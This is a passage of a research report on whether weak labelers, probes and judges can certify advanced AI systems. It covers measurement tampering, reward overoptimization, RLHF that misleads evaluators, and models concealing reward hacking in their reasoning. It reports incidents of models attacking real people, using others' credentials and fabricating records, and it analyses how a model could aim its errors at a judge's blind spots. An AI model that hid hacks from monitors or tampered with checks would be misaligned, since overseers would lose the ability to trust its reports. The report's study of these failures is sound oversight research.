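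The method matched training on correct labels at recognizing correct math solutions and common misconceptions. The test most relevant to certification was telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do badly. Human judges were right 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% without any labels, the same as with correct ones. The correct answers came from what the bloggers reported about themselves, so the researchers could confirm that the model was more accurate than the people. This is direct evidence that a model's own knowledge can go beyond what human labelers can judge, although an error rate of about 20% is far too high for a safety certificate.

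The researchers also built a task to make the method fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. As they expected, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the question pointed to the sun. The method can bring out a standard that is already prominent in the model, but a developer's own standard may not be. For example, a company's rule about which customer data an assistant may mention could be as arbitrary to the model as the rule about the sun.

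### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes still find the truth when a model's outputs are systematically wrong. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a particular kind of mistake if it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the Bob rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

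The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best probe was trained on correct labels and took both the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question as input. It recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

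A harder test combined both problems by training probes only on the easiest quarter of the Alice examples and testing them on the hardest quarter of the Bob examples. The best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.79. That recovered 75% of the gap between a probe trained to follow Bob's errors (0.53) and one trained on correct labels for hard Alice examples (0.87).

Correct labels on easy cases were more useful than all the cases without labels. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used only easy Alice examples, but 15% when it used every example, including the hard Bob ones it was supposed to judge. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the phrasing of the questions for one model, it fell from 67% to about zero, while the best probe that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

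Probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's wrong answers, while those on middle layers usually gave the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as it can on the training distribution. A developer can apply this rule without labels on hard cases, but the researchers arrived at it partly by seeing which layers worked on Bob prompts.

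They also built an anomaly detector, which learns what the probe readings look like on easy Alice examples and flags unusual ones. It separated hard Bob examples from hard Alice examples with an AUROC of up to 0.95. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about half of the Bob examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 100 Bob examples among 10,000 outputs, it would flag about 50 of them and 99 others.

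These results depend on trusted examples, for which the developer must know both the right answer and that the model was answering truthfully. Also, nothing in the setup pushed the quirky models to hide the correct answer. They had learned two ways of answering, and the correct answer was almost as easy to read from their activations when the prompt named Bob as when it named Alice.

### When every measurement looks good

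An AI system might also interfere with the evidence developers use to judge it. For example, a coding agent could alter a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets that resemble this problem. Each has a trusted set, in which all the measurements are accurate, and a larger untrusted set, in which all the measurements sometimes indicate success even though the desired outcome did not occur. A detector has to rank the real successes above these fake ones without any labeled fakes to train on.

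| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements | Best result without correct labels on untrusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after some code runs? | Printed properties of the vault | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Does an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find | Better than the baselines, but far from perfect |
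| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition? | Features of an edited version | Better than the baselines, but well below training with correct labels |
| Program correctness | Is a function correct? | Test results | No better than the simple baselines |

One of the more successful techniques used failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If some measurements indicate success and others failure, something unusual has probably happened. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such cases, then used it to find cases where the tampering had succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques came to a probe trained with correct labels on the diamond dataset.

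The program dataset is the most realistic of the four, and nothing beat the baselines on it. Its trusted set contained only functions of at most four lines. To keep misleading test results out of that set, the researchers removed every short function that was wrong but passed some of its tests. This requires knowing which functions are wrong, and a developer who missed some would train on misleading test results.

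On the stories, some detectors trained on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. A detector trained on correct labels for easy cases can therefore learn a rule that tends to rank hard cases in the wrong order. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves and did not train a model to get past the detectors.

### The 2026 stress tests

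Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) that common benchmarks make both approaches look better than they are. The benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of true and false statements, every question has a definite answer, and no other property is more prominent to the model than truth. The researchers tested a range of prompting and probing methods on Llama 3.1 models with each of these advantages removed.

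They first added a distracting feature to pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt included a professor's preference for one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of politicians' statements, almost all methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt was about correctness. A professor's opinion resembles a reviewer's verdict, so the professor result supports the worry that a probe might find what people would approve rather than what is true.

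The second challenge was imbalanced training data. When the data contained only correct math solutions, CCS and a related method became clearly worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Data containing only wrong solutions did not have this effect, but a developer whose model rarely fails will have mostly correct outputs. The researchers then tested whether the methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. Only one method, a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

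Remarkably, number comparisons helped to detect malicious commands. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.87 means catching only about 23% of malicious sequences at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.75 means catching about 9%.

For the third challenge, the researchers mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the political claims middling scores, but every method was about as confident on them as on the math. A developer could not rely on such scores to accept only the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

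Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One trained a probe on labeled easy cases and unlabeled hard ones together. The other combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. Some of the combined probes tracked factual correctness more than political leaning, and no other method produced this result. But neither remedy was reliable across the three challenges. With the larger model, adding the unlabeled cases to the labeled number comparisons gave worse results on the malicious commands than using the number comparisons alone.

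The tests did not cover methods that fine-tune the whole model, so they don't show how well the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues would hold up. They also excluded weak-to-strong training and models that deliberately interfere with a probe.

### How a certifier could tell

The blog posts show that either approach can produce a better judge than the labeler. A certifier also has to know how many unacceptable outputs get past both the labeler and this judge. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures, in which a method stops working on the real task and no one notices because that task has no correct labels.

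As with assisted judges, one check is to measure sensitivity at increasing levels of difficulty for as long as experts can still grade the results. This check is limited, because in the chess test the gains extended well past the training range and then disappeared.

Certifiers can also use cases whose correct answer does not depend on anyone's judgment. The bloggers' own reports provided such cases, and flaws that the certifier plants in code could too. A developer could train a copy of its model to make known mistakes, as with the quirky models, and test whether a probe catches them. The result applies to real faults only if those faults leave traces in the activations like those of the trained mistakes.

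A probe's flag can be useful even when the certifier doesn't trust the probe. If the probe flags code that reviewers had passed, an expert who now knows where to look may be able to show that the flaw is real, which gives the certifier evidence the labeler would not have found alone.

Showing that failures are rare is harder. Suppose a probe catches half of all unacceptable outputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. By the earlier formula, about 6,000 outputs without a confirmed failure would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and experts would have to clear roughly 60 false alarms. If the probe caught 9% of unacceptable outputs, it would take about 33,000 outputs and 330 false alarms. Both calculations assume that experts can tell a false alarm from a real failure, and that the probe catches faults nobody has recognized at the same rate.

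## Does a weakly trained judge hold up when a model is trained against it?

Weak-to-strong experiments score the student on a fixed set of test examples. But when a developer uses the student as a judge in training, the model being trained keeps producing new outputs and shifts toward those the judge rates highly. Burns and colleagues left this step for future work. In their reward-modeling experiments, they measured how accurately the student predicted preferences but did not train a chat model on its scores.

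A judge can fail this test even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. If the judge scores some bad outputs above good ones, training will make those bad outputs more common, even if the model has no information about the judge.

### How training concentrates failures in the blind spot

Developers often reward high scores while penalizing drift from the original model. The generator then maximizes

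$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. Shifting a little probability from output B to output A gains the difference in their rewards. It costs $\beta$ times the difference in how far their log-probabilities have already risen. At the optimum, gain and cost balance for every pair of outputs, which gives

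$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times \exp(\text{reward}/\beta).$$

Suppose 98.9% of a model's outputs are good, 1% are bad and the judge catches them, and 0.1% are bad and the judge passes them. Bad outputs then make up 0.1% of what passes. Suppose also that the passed bad outputs score $4.6\,\beta$ higher than the good ones, and the caught ones score $4.6\,\beta$ lower. Training then multiplies the odds of a passed bad output relative to a good one by 100.

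| Type of output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| Bad, caught by the judge | 1% | 0.01% |
| Bad, passed by the judge | 0.1% | 9.2% |

With training, the true failure rate rises from 1.1% to 9.2%, while the share of outputs that the judge flags falls from 1% to 0.01%. The judge's sensitivity falls from 91% to 0.1%, although the judge has not changed. If it audited 299 outputs of the trained model, it would have a 97% chance of flagging none, which would seem to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

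The increase in failures depends on the judge scoring the bad outputs it passes higher than the good ones. A judge that gives only a pass or a fail would reward both equally, so training would remove the failures it catches and leave about 0.1% bad outputs, which is an improvement. But the judge would pass nearly all of the remaining failures, so it could no longer provide evidence about how many there are.

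Selection without training has a similar effect. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If the bad outputs that the judge passes always outscore everything else, the chosen output is bad whenever the $n$ outputs include at least one of them. That happens 9.5% of the time with 100 outputs and 63% of the time with 1,000.

### How far can a reward model be trusted?

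Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" scores, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of replies. They then optimized a language model for a smaller reward model's score and tracked the gold score.

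The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; R = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The gold score in the first formula peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

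Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked, or the gap between the two scores. This result is mildly encouraging for weak supervision of strong models, though it covers only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

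Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the range on which the reward model learned. Random errors alone would not explain it. If the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal spread, half of any gain in the measured score is real, so the true score rises more slowly but never falls. The small reward models had learned from labels that were correct by the experiment's standard, so a labeler's blind spots would add another source of error.

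The pattern also appears when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores.

A newer study gives a rule for how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

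$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant. The data can at best identify the best of these, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

They tested the rule by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. It implies that the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

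Both studies measure average quality, but a certificate concerns rare failures. The average can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common, as long as the other outputs improve enough. A model trained until average quality peaks may therefore already fail too often to be certified.

### What happens to human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model against an automatic reward also makes its outputs harder for people to judge. They used three setups, two with questions and one with programs, and the result mentioned earlier comes from the first. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and had ten minutes per program.

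| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly rose in the other two setups either. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a different set of questions. It does not come from evaluators putting in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for answers before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

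The evaluators' sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they caught, fell from 59% to 35% in the first setup, from 53% to 30% in the second, and from 70% to 52% in the third. If a developer reused the old sensitivity in the first setup and an audit confirmed no failures, the correct upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.7 times the one the developer calculated.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each story. In about 86–88% of cases, this was too little to determine the correct answer. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem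 descriptions were cut short.

Chandna and colleagues reran the second setup with a newer model, the full story for both models, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups, and they agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

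Given the critique, the size of the original effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. When the model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, a correct answer is often the easiest way to earn a high score. The original setup shows what can happen when neither condition holds. A weak labeler judging work beyond its ability resembles the reward model that was not given the story, although a strong generator would usually know more than the model in that experiment. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

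### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking is common in current models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), an overview from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

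In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well, which put training pressure on this evidence. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

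During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though the increase in hacking may have had other causes.

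If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. The sensitivity of a monitor that catches every hack the model mentions, and no others, would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A developer who counted hacking terms would have concluded the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

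### Limiting the optimization

One response is to stop optimizing before failures that the judge can't detect become common. If the original model produces unacceptable outputs at a rate $r$, best-of-$n$ sampling produces them at a rate of at most $n\,r$, however bad the judge is, because the chosen output can be unacceptable only if at least one of the $n$ outputs is.

Using the guarantee requires a lot of expert checking. To certify a failure rate below 0.1% after choosing the best of 16 outputs, a developer must show that the original model fails less than 0.00625% of the time. Experts would have to check about 48,000 of its outputs and find all of them acceptable. Training with a KL penalty has a similar guarantee in theory if the rewards lie in a fixed range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a failure can rise by a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$. This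 bound holds for the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

A limit on KL divergence alone offers much weaker protection against rare failures. KL divergence averages over all outputs, so it can stay small even when a rare kind of output becomes much more common. The shift in the first example, from 0.1% to 9.2%, requires a divergence of only 0.34. Choosing the best of three random outputs from the same model gives about 0.43 by the standard formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

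Limiting optimization also gives up some of the improvement from training, and finding the best stopping point requires ground truth. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not produce better outputs at a given distance from the original model.

### Fresh labels on new outputs

A developer can also periodically collect labels on the generator's new outputs and retrain the judge. This helps with mistakes that the judge makes but its labelers would not, such as a reward model's preference for very long answers. Optimization makes those mistakes easier to find because it makes them more common. To have a 95% chance of seeing a bad output, experts would need to check about 3,000 random passed outputs at the original rate of 0.1%, but only 32 at 9.2%.

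Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and retrains the reward model after each, the final gold score rises by

$$b\,d\,\ln k.$$

Four rounds add about $1.4\,b\,d$ and sixteen add about $2.8\,b\,d$, so each further gain of $1.4\,b\,d$ takes four times as many rounds of labeling. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The estimate also leaves the coefficient $a$ unchanged, so retraining does not recover the part of the optimization that selects for random noise.

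A weak labeler would miss the same kinds of failures when labeling new outputs, so the new labels must come from experts who can recognize those failures. The experts have to label again in each round because the outputs keep changing.

### Keeping the certifying judge out of training

The third option is to train against one judge and certify with another. Training then doesn't directly reward the generator for exploiting mistakes that only the certifying judge makes. The certifying judge can also help reveal that the training judge's scores have become misleading.

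The protection from a second judge depends on how much its blind spots overlap with the training judge's. In the first example, the training judge caught bad outputs making up 1% of the total and passed bad outputs making up another 0.1%. A second judge with 70% sensitivity before training might catch 77% of the first group and none of the second. After training, almost all the failures belong to the second group, so this judge's sensitivity would be close to zero. Another judge with the same initial sensitivity might catch every failure in the second group. As with a critic, distinguishing between these two candidate judges requires correct labels on failures that the training judge passed.

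The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were separate from the training reward, yet they accepted more wrong outputs after training. In the programming task, the training reward's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators. A separate judge that agrees this closely with the training reward provides limited protection. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on the model's activations. An earlier version had detected deliberately planted code flaws almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance at detecting the trained model's wrong programs.

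A developer who keeps a judge separate can't use it to improve the model, even if it is the best judge available. Choosing between models by the judge's verdicts also counts as optimization. Suppose a developer tests 20 unacceptable models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the certification test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing each model at 99.75% confidence reduces this to at most 5%, but showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about 6,000 outputs without a failure instead of about 3,000. The stricter test makes passing by luck less likely, but it doesn't correct for the judge's blind spots.

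## What do these results leave unknown about deliberate evasion?

Training a model against a judge can unintentionally produce failures that the judge misses, but this takes many rounds of feedback from that judge. A model that can work out what a judge misses could produce the same failures without feedback, even if that judge had no part in its training. Weak labels provide almost no evidence about whether a strong model does this.

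### Two policies with the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that uses the predictions to find actions that lead to futures that look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The model may have foreseen tampering that the people watching the screen don't know about. The problem is how to train the model to report such knowledge.

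A model trained on people's labels for its answers to questions could do well in two ways. It could report what it knows, or it could report what a person watching the screen would conclude. Both give the same answer whenever the person is right, but when tampering has fooled the person, their label rewards the model for reporting their mistaken conclusion.

The argument also applies to a model that writes code. Suppose one policy never produces a security flaw, while another produces one only where the labeler would pass it. Every output of both policies gets the label "acceptable". By Bayes' rule,

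$$\frac{P(\text{first policy} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{second policy} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{first policy})}{P(\text{second policy})} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{first policy})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{second policy})}.$$

The last fraction is 1, because both policies are certain to produce the same labels. Someone who thought the first policy was nine times as likely as the second before seeing any labels should still think so after seeing a million. The labels do rule out the many policies that often break the standard where the labeler can see it.

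When people use the labels to train a model to judge outputs, the labeler's mistakes push the model toward imitating the labeler. Suppose a learner compares two rules, "give the true answer" and "give the labeler's verdict", and assumes that 5% of labels are random slips. Cases that the labeler judges correctly don't change the odds between the rules. In each case that the labeler gets wrong, the observed label has a probability of 5% under the first rule and 95% under the second, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 toward imitation. If the learner initially favored the truth by 1,000 to 1, three such cases would leave it favoring imitation by about 7 to 1.

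A better labeler helps because the two policies then differ on fewer cases. But as long as the labeler has any blind spot, some policy can exploit it and still get perfect labels.

### Would a pretrained model favor the truth anyway?

If the labels can't distinguish the two policies, we have to judge which one the model follows by how likely each was to begin with. Burns and colleagues suggest these odds are good because a strong pretrained model should already represent the concepts that matter for safety. For instance, if it can write complicated code, it should also represent whether that code follows the user's instructions.

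The experiments partly support this. Students corrected many of their labelers' mistakes, which they would not have done if they only imitated the labelers, and one model identified who wrote blog posts better than people could. Mallen and colleagues found that probes could usually read the right answer inside models trained to give wrong ones. Each result depended on cases where the experimenters knew the truth and the labeler or the model's output was wrong. The results show that the starting odds favored the truth for those models and tasks.

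These results may not fully carry over to deliberate evasion, because a model that can predict a reviewer's verdict may learn to report that verdict instead of what it knows. Truthful reporting is not clearly the simpler rule to learn. Reporting everything the model knows requires translating concepts that people may not have, whereas predicting the reviewer requires only the concepts the reviewer uses.

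The more serious limit is that the reply is about what a model knows, while deliberate evasion is about what it does with that knowledge. A model has to recognize a flaw both to avoid it and to put it where nobody will look. Showing that the model has the true concept therefore rules out ignorance as an explanation for bad outputs, but it doesn't make deliberate evasion less likely.

Current models can act against their own stated judgment. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results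 in models from other developers. A developer who had trained the model to answer correctly about harm, and confirmed that it did, would have learned little about whether it would cause harm. This was not evasion, however, because the model wasn't choosing outputs to pass a check.

### When the model chooses its errors

Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of violation, and a labeler always catches 19 of them and never catches the twentieth. Its sensitivity to honest errors is 95%, but it drops to zero against a model that commits only the twentieth kind.

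In general, if a share $q_k$ of the violations is of kind $k$ and the labeler catches a share $s_k$ of that kind, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_k q_k\, s_k.$$

For honest errors, the shares $q_k$ depend on what the model finds difficult, and a representative sample of past errors can estimate the sum. A model that deliberately evades the check chooses the shares itself and can lower the sum to the smallest $s_k$, so the average over past errors is no longer a reliable estimate.

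The model can evade the labeler without targeting its blind spot exactly. If half of the model's violations fall in the blind spot and the rest are spread evenly over all 20 kinds, the labeler's sensitivity is 47.5%. If nine tenths fall there, the sensitivity is 9.5%.

Testing the labeler on known failures might not reveal a kind of failure that it always misses. If there are 20 equally common kinds and the labeler misses one, a random sample of 100 failures would include about five of that kind, and experts would probably notice that the labeler had missed them all. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds and it misses one, the sample has a 90% chance of including none of that kind. The labeler would then catch all 100 failures, and a certifier could conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 97%. That conclusion is correct for honest errors like those in the sample, but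 sensitivity is still zero for a model that deliberately produces only the kind of failure the labeler misses.

Adding a second labeler also has an uneven effect. If it misses a different kind of violation from the first, the pair's sensitivity rises from 95% to 100% for honest errors and from zero to 100% for the evasive model. If it has the same blind spot, neither figure changes. Diversity among judges therefore helps much more against evasion than against honest error, provided the judges really differ. Goel and colleagues found that capable models' mistakes overlap, which suggests that such models may share blind spots when used as judges.

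Random expert checks are harder to evade, because an output's content does not affect its chance of being selected. If 10 of 10,000 outputs are unacceptable and experts examine 3,000 chosen at random, they have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one, however carefully the model selected them to pass the weak labeler. But the experts must recognize the fault when they see it, and the model must not know which outputs they will examine. The first condition fails once the model's abilities exceed the experts' as well as the weak labeler's. The second may not hold in tests before release, because the model may recognize that the whole exercise is a test.

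A tester can also search for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A user who saw only the finished work might well have approved it. Such a search can prove that a fault exists, but a search that finds nothing bounds the failure rate only to the extent that the auditor would have found and recognized any faults that existed.

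### Can an opposing model find the flaw?

Debate is supposed to remove the evasive model's advantage by giving the labeler a helper as capable as that model. The labeler then only has to recognize a fault once the helper has pointed it out, which is much easier than finding it alone.

A known weakness of debate is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that contains an error neither debater can locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a specific mistake. Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, writes that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that probe it. He also writes that the theory requires the first debater to know how to answer claims correctly.

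The debate results so far do not show whether debate would catch deliberate evasion. Debate helped judges reject more wrong answers in some studies, but nobody had selected the errors for being hard to explain to a judge. The results are therefore evidence about average errors, which a good independent critic can help catch. An evasive model would choose the errors that the critic is least able to help with, and a critic that is a copy of that model might not even try to expose them.

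### The assumption that base models are not deceptive

Burns and colleagues' plan for using weak-to-strong generalization assumes that the pretrained base models are not deceptive. A *base model* has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. The assumption was reasonable for their experiments, because base models are not trained to pursue their own aims from one conversation to the next, and the students had nothing to gain from answering a science question wrongly.

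These results rest on the assumption that the student does not evade deliberately, so all its mistakes count as honest errors. Its accuracy on test questions then shows how well weak labels bring out its knowledge, and that accuracy should hold on similar questions later. Without the assumption, a student could answer every test question correctly, with a perfect performance gap recovered (PGR), and still approve certain outputs in use that it should reject.

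Even with correct labels, a developer would still have to rule out a model that follows the standard only while someone is checking. A model trained on ground truth could answer truthfully on the training and test questions and differently on others, so the strong ceiling also rests on the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Weak labels add to the problem because they mark some wrong answers as correct even during training.

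When developers use the student as a safety classifier, either the classifier or the generator it checks could be deceptive. If only the generator is deceptive, the classifier is still useful, but it may catch a smaller share of that generator's unsafe outputs than its average measured sensitivity suggests. If the classifier is deceptive too, its approvals are not evidence of safety. Starting the classifier from a base model lowers the risk that it is deceptive but doesn't remove it, because nobody can confirm from weak labels that a particular base model is free of deception.

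### A score for deception

*Super(ficial)-alignment* is the most direct attempt to study evasion within the weak-to-strong setup. It tests whether a student that has to give up some harmlessness will do so where its labeler can't detect it. In its hypothetical example, a student learns during training that the labeler does not recognize one drug, infers that the labeler will not recognize a similar one, and misbehaves only on the second.

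In the main reward-modeling experiment, models from the GPT-2 and OPT families had to predict which of two replies people had preferred as more harmless. The labeler trained on 4,000 correct labels and then labeled another 4,000 pairs for the student. A further 4,000 pairs served as the test. The researchers trained each student in three ways:

- With no conflict, the student learned only from the weak labels on harmlessness.
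- With an explicit conflict, training also rewarded the student for leaning further toward the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way.
- With an implicit conflict, the student also learned from 4,000 correctly labeled examples about helpfulness, which sometimes pulls against harmlessness.

They then looked at the test pairs that the student got right without a conflict and wrong with one, which they call the *conflict tax*. A model counts as knowing a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right reply a probability above 0.75. The *deception score* is the share of the conflict tax that falls on pairs that the student knows and the labeler does not:

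$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{newly wrong pairs known to the student but not to the labeler}}{\text{all newly wrong pairs}}.$$

If a conflict made a student wrong on 200 more pairs, and 60 of them were pairs that only the student knew, the score would be 30%. The researchers argue that the pairs only the student knows should be the last that a well-behaved student starts getting wrong. The student is sure of the answers, and the labeler can't correct its mistakes on them.

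Such errors appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose as the gap in ability between labeler and student widened. The effect also appeared when models were trained directly on preferences, with students including Mistral and Llama 3 models. Adding a model of intermediate ability between labeler and student lowered the score somewhat, but much of the problem remained.

Whether the score measures deception is another matter. The weak labels in this study are probabilities, so the student receives a weaker signal exactly where the labeler is unsure. In the explicit conflict, the reward for leaning toward the harmful reply has a weight of 0.5. Let $w$ be the labeler's probability for the right reply and $p$ the student's. While the student leans the wrong way, its loss on the pair is

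$$-w \ln p - (1 - w + 0.5)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = w/1.5$. If the labeler gives the right reply 0.9, this is 0.6, so training pushes the student back past one half to the right answer. If the labeler gives it 0.6, the minimum is at 0.4, and the student can stay wrong. The dividing line is $w = 0.75$. That is also the study's main threshold for whether the labeler knows a pair.

So a student that only minimizes its loss, without representing a labeler, would tend to make its new errors on pairs the labeler does not know. The match is only approximate, because the errors are counted on new pairs and the researchers report that the pattern does not depend on the threshold. The implicit conflict has no such exact cutoff, but a second objective will still outweigh an uncertain label more easily than a confident one.

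The score could also grow with the capability gap because a stronger student knows more of what the labeler doesn't, even if its errors are no more selective. Suppose the labeler doesn't know 400 pairs, and the conflict makes the student wrong on one in ten of them, whether or not the student knows the answer. If one student knows 100 of the 400, then 10 of its 40 new errors count as deception, for a score of 25%. If a stronger student knows 240, then 24 of its 40 new errors count, for a score of 60%. A rising score would indicate selective behavior only if it rose faster than the share of pairs unknown to the labeler that the student knows.

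The result still matters for certification because the labeler catches a smaller share of errors when more of them fall in its blind spot, whatever the cause. In these experiments, a conflict between two ordinary training goals was enough to produce some of those errors. The experiments are good evidence for that effect but weak evidence for deliberate evasion, because they don't show that a student took account of who was checking.

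### Models that suspect a test

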